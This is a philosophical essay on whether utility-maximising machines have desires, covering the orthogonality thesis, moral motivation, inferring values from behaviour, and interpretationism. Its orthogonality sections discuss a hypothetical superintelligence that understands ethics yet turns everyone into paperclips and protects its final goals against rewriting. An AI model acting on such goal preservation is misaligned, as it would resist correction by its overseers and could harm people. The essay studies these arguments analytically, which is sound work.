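The indexical reading is less helpful to someone who hopes machines will discover what is good. On its simplest version, "this is good" means "I approve of this". A machine that believed this about an act would be describing its own attitude, not finding a reason to change it. Two people who disagreed about what is good would not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume they are alike in relevant ways, a difference in approval can still show that one of them is mistaken. But an AI system may not be enough like its users for that assumption to hold.

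Lewis found one anti-Humean theory unproblematic. It says that V(A) = Cr(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, so a rational agent wants A to the extent that A would make G likely. Learning A does not change Cr(G | A), so the equation satisfies Invariance. Lewis made little effort to refute this theory, and Campbell suggests that he thought it had no real chance of being true because it requires all rational agents to have the same ultimate aim. Campbell argues that Lewis's original theory leads to a similar equation in which each agent can have a different G, so rational agents can still want different things.

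The equation is also easy to build into a machine. If an agent assigns utility 1 to every outcome in which G is true and 0 to every other outcome, its expected utility for A is Cr(G | A). A Humean would say that such an agent has a single basic desire, for the good, and uses its beliefs only to work out how to satisfy that desire.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of whether knowing what is good motivates an agent in practical terms. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to making as many paperclips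 as possible. He allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and that a machine that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The Humean theory supports the thesis by ruling out one objection to it, that enough intelligence would bring beliefs that necessarily motivate. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, for any of three reasons:

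- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- A highly intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that it had nothing clearly corresponding to beliefs and desires.

John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), tests whether these reasons make the thesis independent of the Humean theory. He imagines an opponent who believes in objective moral facts and thinks that anyone who learns them will act on them. She will reject the appeal to overriding desires because she thinks moral beliefs override desires. The disagreement matters because Bostrom's first reason works only if motivating beliefs are weak enough for any goal to outweigh them. In practice that is very close to the Humean theory, since the beliefs would never decide what the agent did.

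Danaher finds it hard to imagine a machine with no counterparts to beliefs and desires. Even if such a machine is possible, it protects the orthogonality thesis only if "final goal" means something other than a desire. Bostrom's remaining reason is the strongest and, as Danaher notes, needs only the modest claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs in every domain, even though people would presumably design AI systems to form true beliefs. Danaher has some sympathy with the opponent's view, but he still recommends acting as if the thesis were true, because the philosophical objections are uncertain and the risks are large.

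Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for the thesis without taking sides about moral facts. If engineers give an agent its utility function as a separate part of the program, he thinks the thesis is trivially true, because they could replace that function with any other. The courier would plan just as well if its table assigned 10 to getting stuck. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must claim that for some goal no efficient agent could exist, even if a highly motivated human society spent a million years trying to build one. This is a good argument that machines with strange goals are possible. It is less useful for systems that don't keep their goals in a separate part, although Armstrong gives other arguments about those, including one based on the enormous variety of goals that humans already have.

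Some recent writers doubt that intelligence and values are separable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inherently full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The argument is plausible for animals, but it doesn't show that the values must be good, or that engineers couldn't build intelligence in some other way.

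### Whether moral knowledge would restrict an AI's goals

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to. But an AI could discover a moral truth without caring about it, so the argument needs a link between knowledge and motivation. Motivational internalism supplies that link. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least some motivation to act on it.

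One argument against the orthogonality thesis is that moral reasoning depends on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a superintelligence (an AI vastly more intelligent than humans) would also be excellent at ethics. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that it might be, but argues that it could answer every question about what it ought to do, and write first-rate papers on ethics, and still care only about paperclips. It might also be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that language models already show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes such ability in ethics plausible but doesn't show what motivates them.

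The other argument, from Olle Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and internalism is true. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. Realists are more likely to reject internalism, so fewer specialists hold both realism and internalism than these figures might suggest.

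Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow any of it, a strong internalist says that she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to do what she advises. She may be using "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is not comforting.

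Häggström's side can answer that if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, the indifferent professor doesn't fully understand them. On this view, a superintelligence should not have such a gap in its understanding. Bostrom replies that the gap might not make it less intelligent. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants. A paperclip maker that lacked full moral understanding might likewise be brilliant at making paperclips.

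For moral truths to restrict the orthogonality thesis, then, moral understanding must be *useful*. The best argument that it would be has three premises:

1. Anyone who fully understands the moral truths will act on them.
2. Human behaviour depends so much on these truths that nobody can predict it accurately without understanding them.
3. To achieve a goal that seriously affects people, an agent must predict how they will behave.

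A machine that planned to turn the world into paperclips would have to expect resistance from people and plan around it. It would learn what is right by learning to predict people, and so would give up the plan. If the premises are true, they rule out a large and important set of combinations of intelligence and goals. They don't rule out all of them, because a highly intelligent machine that counted sand on an uninhabited planet would have no people to predict.

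The second premise is the weakest. An atheist can predict when devout neighbours will fast by learning what they believe God requires. A machine could predict people in the same way by representing what they think is right. The argument can rule this out only if people respond to moral truths in ways that their own moral beliefs don't capture. The third premise also fails for a machine so powerful that nothing people did could stop it. So even if moral truths motivate those who understand them, showing that dangerous machines must understand them would require a further discovery about human behaviour.

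### What a maximiser would need

Suppose the courier robot comes across an injured person in the corridor while making a fast delivery. Stopping to call for help would make the delivery slow, reducing its value from 10 to 7. The robot also has a credence that stopping would be good. Even if that credence is 1, the robot drives on, because its current table has no value for doing good that the credence could multiply.

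An engineer could add an entry worth 5 to the robot's table for doing something good. Stopping then has an expected utility of 7 + 5c, where c is the credence that stopping is good. At a credence of 0.1 this is 7.5, less than the 10 for driving on, so the robot drives on. If new evidence raises the credence to 0.9, stopping is worth 11.5 and the robot calls for help. The new belief about what is good changes what the robot does only because the table already included a value for goodness. If the entry were worth only 2, stopping would be worth at most 9, and the robot would drive on even when certain that stopping was good. Such a robot would be an example of Bostrom's overriding desires.

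The engineer could instead make the utilities estimates of goodness, like the one the robot revised using customers' ratings. If the robot is undecided between several theories of what is good, the utility of stopping is its average goodness under those theories, weighted by the robot's credence in each. Gregory could say that these estimates are beliefs about what the robot has reason to do, and therefore count as its desires. A Humean could still attribute to the robot a separate desire for whatever is best.

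In both designs, the robot's beliefs about goodness can affect what it does only if something connects them to its choices. A maximiser that lacks this connection is unlikely to add it. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, because it will achieve more of what it now wants if it keeps wanting it. If the original courier could rewrite its own table, it would judge the change by its current table, under which stopping for injured people only slows deliveries.

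## What a utility function says about what an agent wants

The courier robot's engineers can read its utilities from the table they wrote. People, animals and most trained machines have no table that anyone can read, so decision theorists usually infer their utilities from their choices. An agent's choices reveal a good deal about its utilities, but much less about what it believes and wants.

### From choices to utilities

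Until the early twentieth century, "utility" usually meant an amount of pleasure. The economist Vilfredo Pareto and others objected that nobody could measure it. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk has ranked three drinks, but the utilities 100, 0 and −8 fit her choices just as well as 3, 2 and 1. Expected utility is an average, which depends on the gaps between the numbers, so it would make no sense if only the ranking were real. Raising the courier's value for a slow delivery from 7 to 9 would not change the order of the three outcomes, but it would make the robot take the stairs even at a credence of 0.8 in the lift.

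In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey realised that choices under uncertainty reveal the sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities as well as their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his idea in 1944. Suppose an observer can't see the courier robot's table of utilities. She arbitrarily assigns 0 to being stuck and 1 to a fast delivery. Then she offers the robot a choice between a slow delivery for certain and a lottery that gives a fast delivery with a stated probability and otherwise leaves the robot stuck. If the robot is indifferent when the chance of a fast delivery is 70 per cent, a slow delivery must have a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7.

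The method works only if the agent's preferences are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out the conditions, or axioms, that they must meet:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other lottery between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
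- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, then replacing B with A as one of the prizes in a lottery never makes the lottery worse.
- **Reduction:** the agent cares only about the overall chance of each final prize, not about how many stages the lottery has.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent meets all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its unit and its zero point. If U is one such function, the others have the form x × U + y, where x is positive. Temperature scales work the same way, so twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The courier's table could equally well read 100, 70 and 0, or 20, 17 and 10. On all these scales, a slow delivery is 70 per cent of the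 way from being stuck to a fast delivery.

Maurice, an example from the philosopher John Broome, has preferences that seem to go in a circle. He would choose Rome over the mountains, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. No utility function over these three options fits his preferences. The circle disappears if staying at home out of cowardice is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid sightseeing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* handles similar cases this way, because it takes a utility function to cover everything the agent cares about. This is reasonable for Maurice, who does care about cowardice. But an observer who may divide outcomes as finely as she likes can make almost any behaviour fit a utility function.

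### Summaries and causes

The theorem is about patterns of choice, whatever produces them, so it is compatible with both the behavioural and the mentalistic readings of utility that Thoma distinguishes. Wedgwood draws much the same distinction in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, between formalists and realists. Formalists think the function only redescribes how the agent ranks the options, while realists think the strength of a preference is a further fact about the agent's mind.

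The axioms play different roles in the two views. Some, such as transitivity and independence, require coherence. Others require the agent to rank every pair of options in a certain domain, which is infinite in the versions of the theorem that Wedgwood considers. He argues that even a fully rational agent need not have a complete ranking of this kind. For a formalist, an agent without one has no unique utility function. A realist can say that it has a unique utility function anyway, although the theorem can't establish this. The courier, a good example for the realist, has no way to compare a fast delivery with peace in Syria, but the 10 in its memory still makes it go to the lift.

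Realists don't have to suppose that agents calculate expected utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose, but not how the agent should choose them. A musician who tried to work out the expected utility of every possible next note would probably ruin the performance, and habits can produce the best available act with much less effort. So the same choices might come from a stored table of values, from a habit, or from the two lines of the lookup robot. A formalist would ascribe the same utilities in each case, but anyone who agrees with Davidson that a desire is a cause of action will want to know which of these produced the choices.

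Even an agent's ranking is hard to observe, because offering someone a choice changes what she believes. Suppose a researcher offers a woman peace in Syria or a lottery between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. If she takes the offer seriously, she comes to believe that one of these things is about to happen, and her choice reflects that new belief. People also choose at random between things they like equally, and a person may pass over a real banana because she thinks it is wax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists who gave up measurable utility in the 1930s still thought of preferences as mental evaluations, not as rationalisations of behaviour after the fact.

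### Whether every agent has a utility function

People sometimes argue that desires are everywhere:

1. All behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. So every agent has a utility function.
3. Anything that has a utility function has desires.
4. So every agent has desires.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't support the first premise, since it applies only to agents who satisfy the axioms. The premise is trivially true, however, because an observer can assign 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to its doing anything else. A thermostat then maximises utility by turning on the heating when the room is cold, and a pebble does so by rolling downhill. The observer has to know what the system does before she can write such a function, so no behaviour could count against it, and she can't learn anything new from it about what the system will do.

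Some defenders of the argument reply that Pythagoras's theorem is also a kind of tautology, and people find it useful. They say that knowing a system's utility function shows which outcomes the system tends to bring about. This is informative about people, who can do so many different things that knowing what someone wants rules out nearly all of them. But a thermostat can only turn the heating up or down, so someone who already knows when it does each learns nothing more from being told that it likes a warm room.

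The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is a harder case because it seems to have a goal. Some older models have a sensor that detects unusually heavy dirt, and they go over a filthy patch until it improves. But they can't detect whether the room as a whole is clean. They stop when the battery runs down or the owner switches them off, and if someone holds one in the air, its wheels keep turning. The owner wants a clean room, and the designers wanted the machine to produce one. The only goal one could plausibly ascribe to the Roomba itself is getting rid of heavy dirt.

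Suppose a man spends a month correcting errors in an encyclopedia for an employer who gave a false name, never reads his emails and will never pay him. He is achieving as little as the Roomba in the air, but he would stop if he found out. A more sophisticated vacuum cleaner might similarly detect that it was off the ground and find a way down. If someone replaced its suction with a can of black spray paint, it would detect that the floor was getting worse and try something else. These cases suggest that testing whether a system keeps producing the same result when circumstances change in ways its designers didn't plan for is more informative than fitting a utility function. Passing this test is a matter of degree, because engineers could build a long series of vacuum cleaners, each a little harder to trick than the last.

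The argument also uses "utility function" for different things. It can mean the goals an agent represents and uses to plan, or the goals an observer infers from a long record of what the agent does. It can also mean the goals an agent eventually settles on if it can revise them, which may be unlike either of the others. The first premise establishes only the kind of function an observer infers, but the third is plausible only for goals the agent itself represents. A function can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly without the agent representing it. For example, a function that assigned 1 to every turn a Roomba would make, in every room anyone might put it in, could be far too large for the Roomba's memory, so the robot couldn't be using it to decide where to turn.

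Interpretationists could reject the demand for an inner representation. They hold that a system has desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. But they can't accept the argument as it stands either, because a utility function constructed to fit the behaviour doesn't explain it.

### Dividing choices between belief and desire

The observer who offered the courier lotteries told it the probabilities. Agents usually have to rely on their own credences, so an observer must discover those as well as the utilities. Ramsey showed how to do both. Suppose the observer already knows the courier's utilities and then finds it indifferent between the lift and the stairs. Its credence that the lift works must then be 0.7, because the two options have equal expected utility only at that credence. Ramsey proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his eight axioms, only one credence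 function fits them, together with a utility function that is unique except for its unit and zero point.

But this method assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world, which is often false. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. If utilities can depend on the state, a change in credence can be offset by a change in utility. If we replace the credence Cr(S) in any state S with some other positive credence Cr′(S), and multiply every utility in that state by Cr(S) / Cr′(S), the product of credence and utility stays the same, so every expected utility does too.

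The table compares the courier with a second robot built on this recipe.

| | The lift works | The lift fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Courier's credence** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Take the lift | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the stairs | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Second robot's credence** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the lift | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the stairs | 11.2 | 2.8 | 7 |

The second robot is much less confident that the lift is working. It also cares four times as much about a slow delivery when the lift is working as when it is broken. These differences cancel out, so both robots take the lift. Offering them bets on the lift wouldn't distinguish them, because the second robot would also value its winnings differently in the two states.

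Watching the robots learn doesn't help either. When they hear the grinding noise, they update by Bayes's rule, and the courier's credence falls to 0.6 and the second robot's to about 0.27. The courier's expected utilities are then 6 for the lift and 7 for the stairs, while the second robot's are about 4.4 and 5.1, so both take the stairs. The second robot's expected utilities are lower by the same proportion, which doesn't affect its choices. Each robot's credences respond to evidence and its utilities don't, but nobody could tell from their behaviour alone which robot had which credences and utilities.

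*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* describes an even looser fit between an agent's utility function and what it wants. If a probability function and a utility function represent an agent's preferences, then some pair of probability functions does too, and one can mix these until it is no longer clear which stands for beliefs and which for values. The post raises the possibility that the human division between beliefs and values might be an accident of evolution. A comment on the post suggests two practical reasons for the division. An agent that keeps its values separate has to revise only half its numbers when it gets new evidence, and people who start from similar beliefs can share their conclusions without going through all the evidence.

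If the division has such advantages, it is a fact about how an agent works, and inspecting the agent might reveal it. An engineer who opened the two robots would find 0.8 stored in one and 0.5 in the other. A realist can therefore say that the robots have different beliefs and values even though they make the same choices. *realism and representations in decision theory* defends such a view, arguing that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A formalist has to treat the two rows of credences as different descriptions of one pattern, so there is no fact about which part of it is belief and which is desire.

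These robots never make mistakes by their own standards. When an agent might be irrational, its behaviour shows even less about what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and is trying to infer the person's reward function, which here plays the role of a utility function. They describe the person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

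This allows at least three explanations of the courier's choices. The robot might value fast deliveries and choose well. It might hate fast deliveries and always choose what is worst by its own standards. Or it might value nothing and simply be built to take the lift when there is no noise.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour probably won't identify what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure, an explanation on which the person values nothing is about as simple as any can be, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. So is one on which the person is rewarded for doing whatever they actually do. Reversing all the values in an explanation adds little complexity, since it takes only a minus sign on the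 planner and another on the reward function. A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the first two because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

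The shortest explanation depends partly on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible accounts are longer. But the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is the most serious one for inferring desires from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions.

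The theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. Someone who opened the courier and found its table could rule out the explanation that it values nothing, or at least show that stored numbers guide its choices. She would still have to interpret the numbers. Another robot might store 0 for a fast delivery, 3 for a slow one and 10 for being stuck, and pick the option with the lowest average. If she read these numbers as utilities, she would conclude that the robot most prefers getting stuck and always acts against its own wishes. It makes more sense to read them as penalties, because the program minimises them.

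### Preferring and wanting

Suppose an engineer subtracts 8 from every entry in the courier's table, so that a fast delivery is worth 2, a slow one −1 and being stuck −8. At a credence of 0.8, the lift now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0, and the stairs have −1. The lift is still better by 1, so the robot still takes it, and its choices at every other credence stay the same too. Only the zero point has changed, and that is arbitrary, so the new minus sign doesn't mean that the robot used to want a slow delivery and now wants to avoid one. The utilities represent which outcomes the robot prefers and by how much, but not whether it wants any of them.

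People, too, can prefer something without wanting it. In one of Phillips-Brown's cases, kidnappers tell you to shoot one of two people and say they will shoot both if you refuse. You prefer shooting one person to letting both die, but you don't want to shoot anyone. In another, you are so depressed that you want nothing, though you still prefer some things to others. These cases are a problem for a popular view, which goes back to Lewis among others, that to want something is to prefer it to certain alternatives.

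People also want things that aren't their first choice. You might find both pizza and ramen appealing for dinner, but not hot dogs. Even if pizza appeals to you most, you also want to go to the ramen shop. Some defenders of the preference view reply that "want" can refer to different standards of value. Pizza is best by the standard of bread and cheese, and ramen is best by the standard of noodles in broth. Phillips-Brown answers with an example in which you draw a ticket from a hat. One ticket is worth 50 dollars, another is worth 100, and the rest are worth nothing. You want to get the 50-dollar ticket, and you also want to get the 100-dollar one. Only money is at stake, so the 50-dollar ticket isn't best by any standard.

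The preference view can answer the kidnapping case more easily than the depression case. Its defenders can say that shooting isn't your best alternative, because you would much rather be somewhere else. They can also say that in some sense you do want to shoot, all things considered. Phillips-Brown grants that this may be true to say in some conversations, but in others it is plainly true to say that you don't. Adding alternatives doesn't answer the depression case, because however many there are, one of them will be best, and the depressed person doesn't want that one either.

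His own proposal is that you want whatever you consider good enough. It is true to say that someone wants a thing if its expected value to them reaches a threshold that depends on the purposes of the conversation. When you and a friend are discussing where to eat, anything clearly better than cooking at home may be good enough, so you want both pizza and ramen. When you are in the car and your friend needs to know which way to turn, only your favourite counts, so you want pizza and not ramen. If you are a gourmet complaining that nothing in town compares with New York, you want neither. Your preferences are the same in all three cases. The proposal also explains mixed feelings. A parent may want a daughter to take over the family business and also want her not to, because both outcomes are good enough.

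One could instead look for a threshold in the agent's own attitudes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the utility of a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", as the line between positive and negative desire. Anything above the line would be better than what the agent expects on average. Subtracting 8 from every entry also lowers the line by 8, so the same things stay above it. If the courier is certain to take the lift at a credence of 0.8, the line is at 8 on the original scale. A fast delivery is above it, while a slow delivery and getting stuck are below.

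This doesn't capture wanting, though it is better than choosing zero at random. Suppose the kidnap victim counts each death as −1 and thinks she is as likely to shoot as to refuse. The line is then at −1.5, so shooting, at −1, counts as something she positively desires. The measure makes the opposite mistake with the courier. After the robot hears the noise and is certain to take the stairs, the line is at 7, exactly the value of a slow delivery, so by this measure it doesn't desire the outcome it is working towards.

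What an agent wants also depends on its beliefs. Schwarz, in *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire*, discusses someone who has won a flight to Paris, Berlin or Rio and would like Paris best. Kyle Blumberg and John Hawthorne argue that this person clearly wants to fly to Europe. Schwarz adds that enemies in Berlin will kill him, and that a coin toss will send him to Rio on heads, Berlin on tails, and Paris only if the coin lands on its edge. He would now give everything he has to be sent to Rio. It seems wrong to say that he wants to fly to Europe, and an account based on expected value explains why, since a flight to Europe would almost certainly take him to Berlin.

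Both sides may be right. In a later paper, *Desiderative Lockeanism*, Phillips-Brown describes Mo, a runner who loves to win fairly but would rather lose than cheat. He knows he can win the next race only by cheating. If someone asks whether Mo wants to win, "of course, but he'd have to cheat" and "no, because he'd have to cheat" could each be a true answer. On the revised account, Mo wants to win if at least one of the ways of winning under discussion is good enough for him. The traveller likewise wants to fly to Europe if the speakers are thinking of Paris, but not if they are thinking of what will probably happen.

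If this is right, two people could disagree about whether the courier wants a slow delivery without disagreeing about anything inside the robot, because a slow delivery is good enough compared with being stuck but not compared with a fast one. The robot wouldn't need an extra component to turn its preferences into wants. But the account only defines when an agent that already has credences and values counts as wanting something. It doesn't settle whether a table in a robot's memory is the right kind of thing to provide values.

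Philosophers also disagree about whether people are fundamentally motivated by desires for single things or by comparisons between things. In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Schulz (2015) thinks neither the structure of decision theory nor computational efficiency can settle this, but that the comparative view makes some observed patterns in human decisions easier to explain. If people are fundamentally motivated by comparisons, we can't deny that the courier has desires just because its numbers only represent comparisons between outcomes.

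Comparisons also seem to leave out the difference between attraction and aversion. One person might hurry to the lift because she is eager to make a fast delivery, while another makes exactly the same choices because he dreads every alternative. In Sinhababu's terms, she has a positive desire and he has an aversion. A table of 10, 7 and 0 seems to fit her, and a table of 2, −1 and −8 seems to fit him better, but the two tables are equivalent. If this difference is part of what desires are, a utility function doesn't capture it, even when the function corresponds to something real in the agent's mind.

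### Ends and means

The values in the courier's table resemble intrinsic desires, and the expected values of its acts resemble instrumental ones. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term "intrinsic utility function" for a function that assigns numbers to possibilities, each of which settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. If you want a hammer only to hang a picture, learning that the wall is solid concrete should end your desire for the hammer but not your desire to see the picture on the wall.

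Expected values also explain why two instrumental desires don't always combine into a desire to do both things. You may want to clean the bathroom with bleach, because it kills germs, and want to clean it with ammonia, because it removes grease. But Phillips-Brown points out that you don't want to use both, since the mixture gives off deadly fumes. Using either cleaner has a high expected value, assuming you don't also use the other.

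An agent need not have a separate layer of final values, however. *probability is real and value is complex* suggests thinking of agents as having estimates of expected value for everything, with no underlying utility function that these are expectations of. This relies on a version of Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of an event is an average of the values of the more specific ways it could happen. Each of those ways can be divided further, perhaps without end. For example, a fast delivery to the third floor might be worth more than one to the fourth, and every further detail might also affect its value. Such an agent could still care about some things for their own sake, but nobody could find out which by looking for the most basic entries in its memory.

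A more revealing test is whether a value changes when the agent's beliefs change. Suppose the engineers chose 10 for a fast delivery because they thought each one had a 50 per cent chance of bringing in another order, which they valued at 20. If customers stopped placing further orders, the engineers would lose interest in speed. The robot courier has no credence about further orders, so no news about them could reduce the 10, and it would keep hurrying to the lift. The 10 therefore works like an intrinsic desire in the robot, even though the engineers wanted fast deliveries only as a means to more business.

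## Theories of desire applied to a utility maximiser

The 10 in the courier's table steers the robot towards fast deliveries, and information about customers doesn't change it. Whether that makes it a desire depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about. A thermostat is a useful comparison because it also acts on a stored number but does much less with it. If its dial is set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 and off when the reading returns to 20. The courier, by contrast, plans with an explicit utility function.

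### Interpretationism

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett were among the main defenders of interpretationism, the view that a system has desires whenever ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. If this view is right, a system's desires are states of the whole system, not parts that someone could find by opening it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in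 this way really has beliefs and desires.

Dennett's main argument is that the intentional stance reveals patterns we would miss if we used only physics. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and asks the caller, who is bringing the boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian who could track every particle would make the same prediction, but only after a huge calculation that included the car braking at a junction five miles away. The Martian would also miss that a different road or a different shop would have led to the same result. The pattern common to these possible journeys is that the driver wants to bring wine home.

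In *Inquiry* (1984), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Under his definition of desire, which *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes, someone desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs were true. She believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true.

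These definitions explain belief and desire in terms of each other, so behaviour constrains only the combination of the two. The thermostat's behaviour fits a desire for 20 degrees and a belief that the switch warms the room. It also fits a desire to keep the room away from 20 degrees and a false belief that the switch cools it. If that belief were true, turning the switch on in a cold room would move the temperature further from 20 degrees.

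Dennett avoids this result by starting with the beliefs and desires that the system *ought* to have. He ascribes a false belief only if something explains how the system came by it, such as a lie from a trusted friend, and nothing like that has happened to the thermostat. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer needs. Davidson was stricter and thought that only creatures that can interpret one another's speech have beliefs and desires, which excludes both the thermostat and the courier.

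### Whether interpretationism makes desires too cheap

Many people object that, without a restriction like Davidson's, interpretationism ascribes desires to almost everything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes "pure" versions of the view, which might imply that even thermometers have beliefs and desires, from "supplemented" versions, which require more than a fitting interpretation.

Dennett raises the problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description is as empty as a utility function made up to fit a pebble, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. Dennett therefore requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a thing improve our predictions of it, and in the lectern's case it does not.

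However, the predictive gain from ascribing desires seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who understands thermostats gains nothing by ascribing desires to one, but a Martian might gain nothing by ascribing them to people. Dennett answers that the patterns are there whether or not anyone needs them. This is convincing for the driver with the wine, who could succeed in countless ways, but less so for a thermostat, which has only one way to warm a room.

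Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turns this difference into a requirement, the "unity condition". Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical explains all of this behaviour, so there is no reason to add that the creature wants food. There is a reason to say this of an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, because its actions may have nothing in common except that each is likely to get it food. The thermostat fails this test, because a low reading always has the same effect.

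In its original building, the courier barely does better, because a two-line lookup table could do the same job. But if it has to combine ten signals about the lift, the many combinations that send it to the lift may have nothing in common except that they make a fast delivery likely enough to be worth the risk. Citing its desire for a fast delivery then helps explain its behaviour. The unity condition therefore makes having desires a matter of degree, which depends on the variety of situations a system can deal with as well as on its having a utility function.

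Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* also distinguishes degrees of goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them, where "aims for" means only that ascribing the goal is useful. A bacterium and a chess program qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. The thermostat is a borderline case, since it maintains a temperature but only in one kind of situation. High-level goal-directedness requires the system to represent the values of outcomes separately from how its actions affect them, and to calculate the best action from both. The courier does this, but the lookup robot doesn't. Dung thinks that acting for a reason may require still more, such as being able to reflect on one's reasons and reject them.

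List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects to Dennett's view that being usefully predictable as an agent is what makes something an agent. In List's view, agency is a real capacity, and the success of intentional explanations is only evidence of it. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity *consists* in its usefulness to them. On this view, an interpretation can be useful and still mistaken.

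List excludes the thermostat because a mechanical explanation of it works at least as well, and excludes a chess computer for the same reason, since one could describe it as a device that moves from each position to a fixed next position. The second exclusion is doubtful, because no one could write out all those pairs of positions, and the only manageable way to specify the next position is as the one that scores best by the program's own objective. List acknowledges in a note that such a description may not have eliminated the language of choice. List also defines desires broadly enough to include assignments of utility to possible states, and by that definition the chess computer and the courier both seem to have desires.

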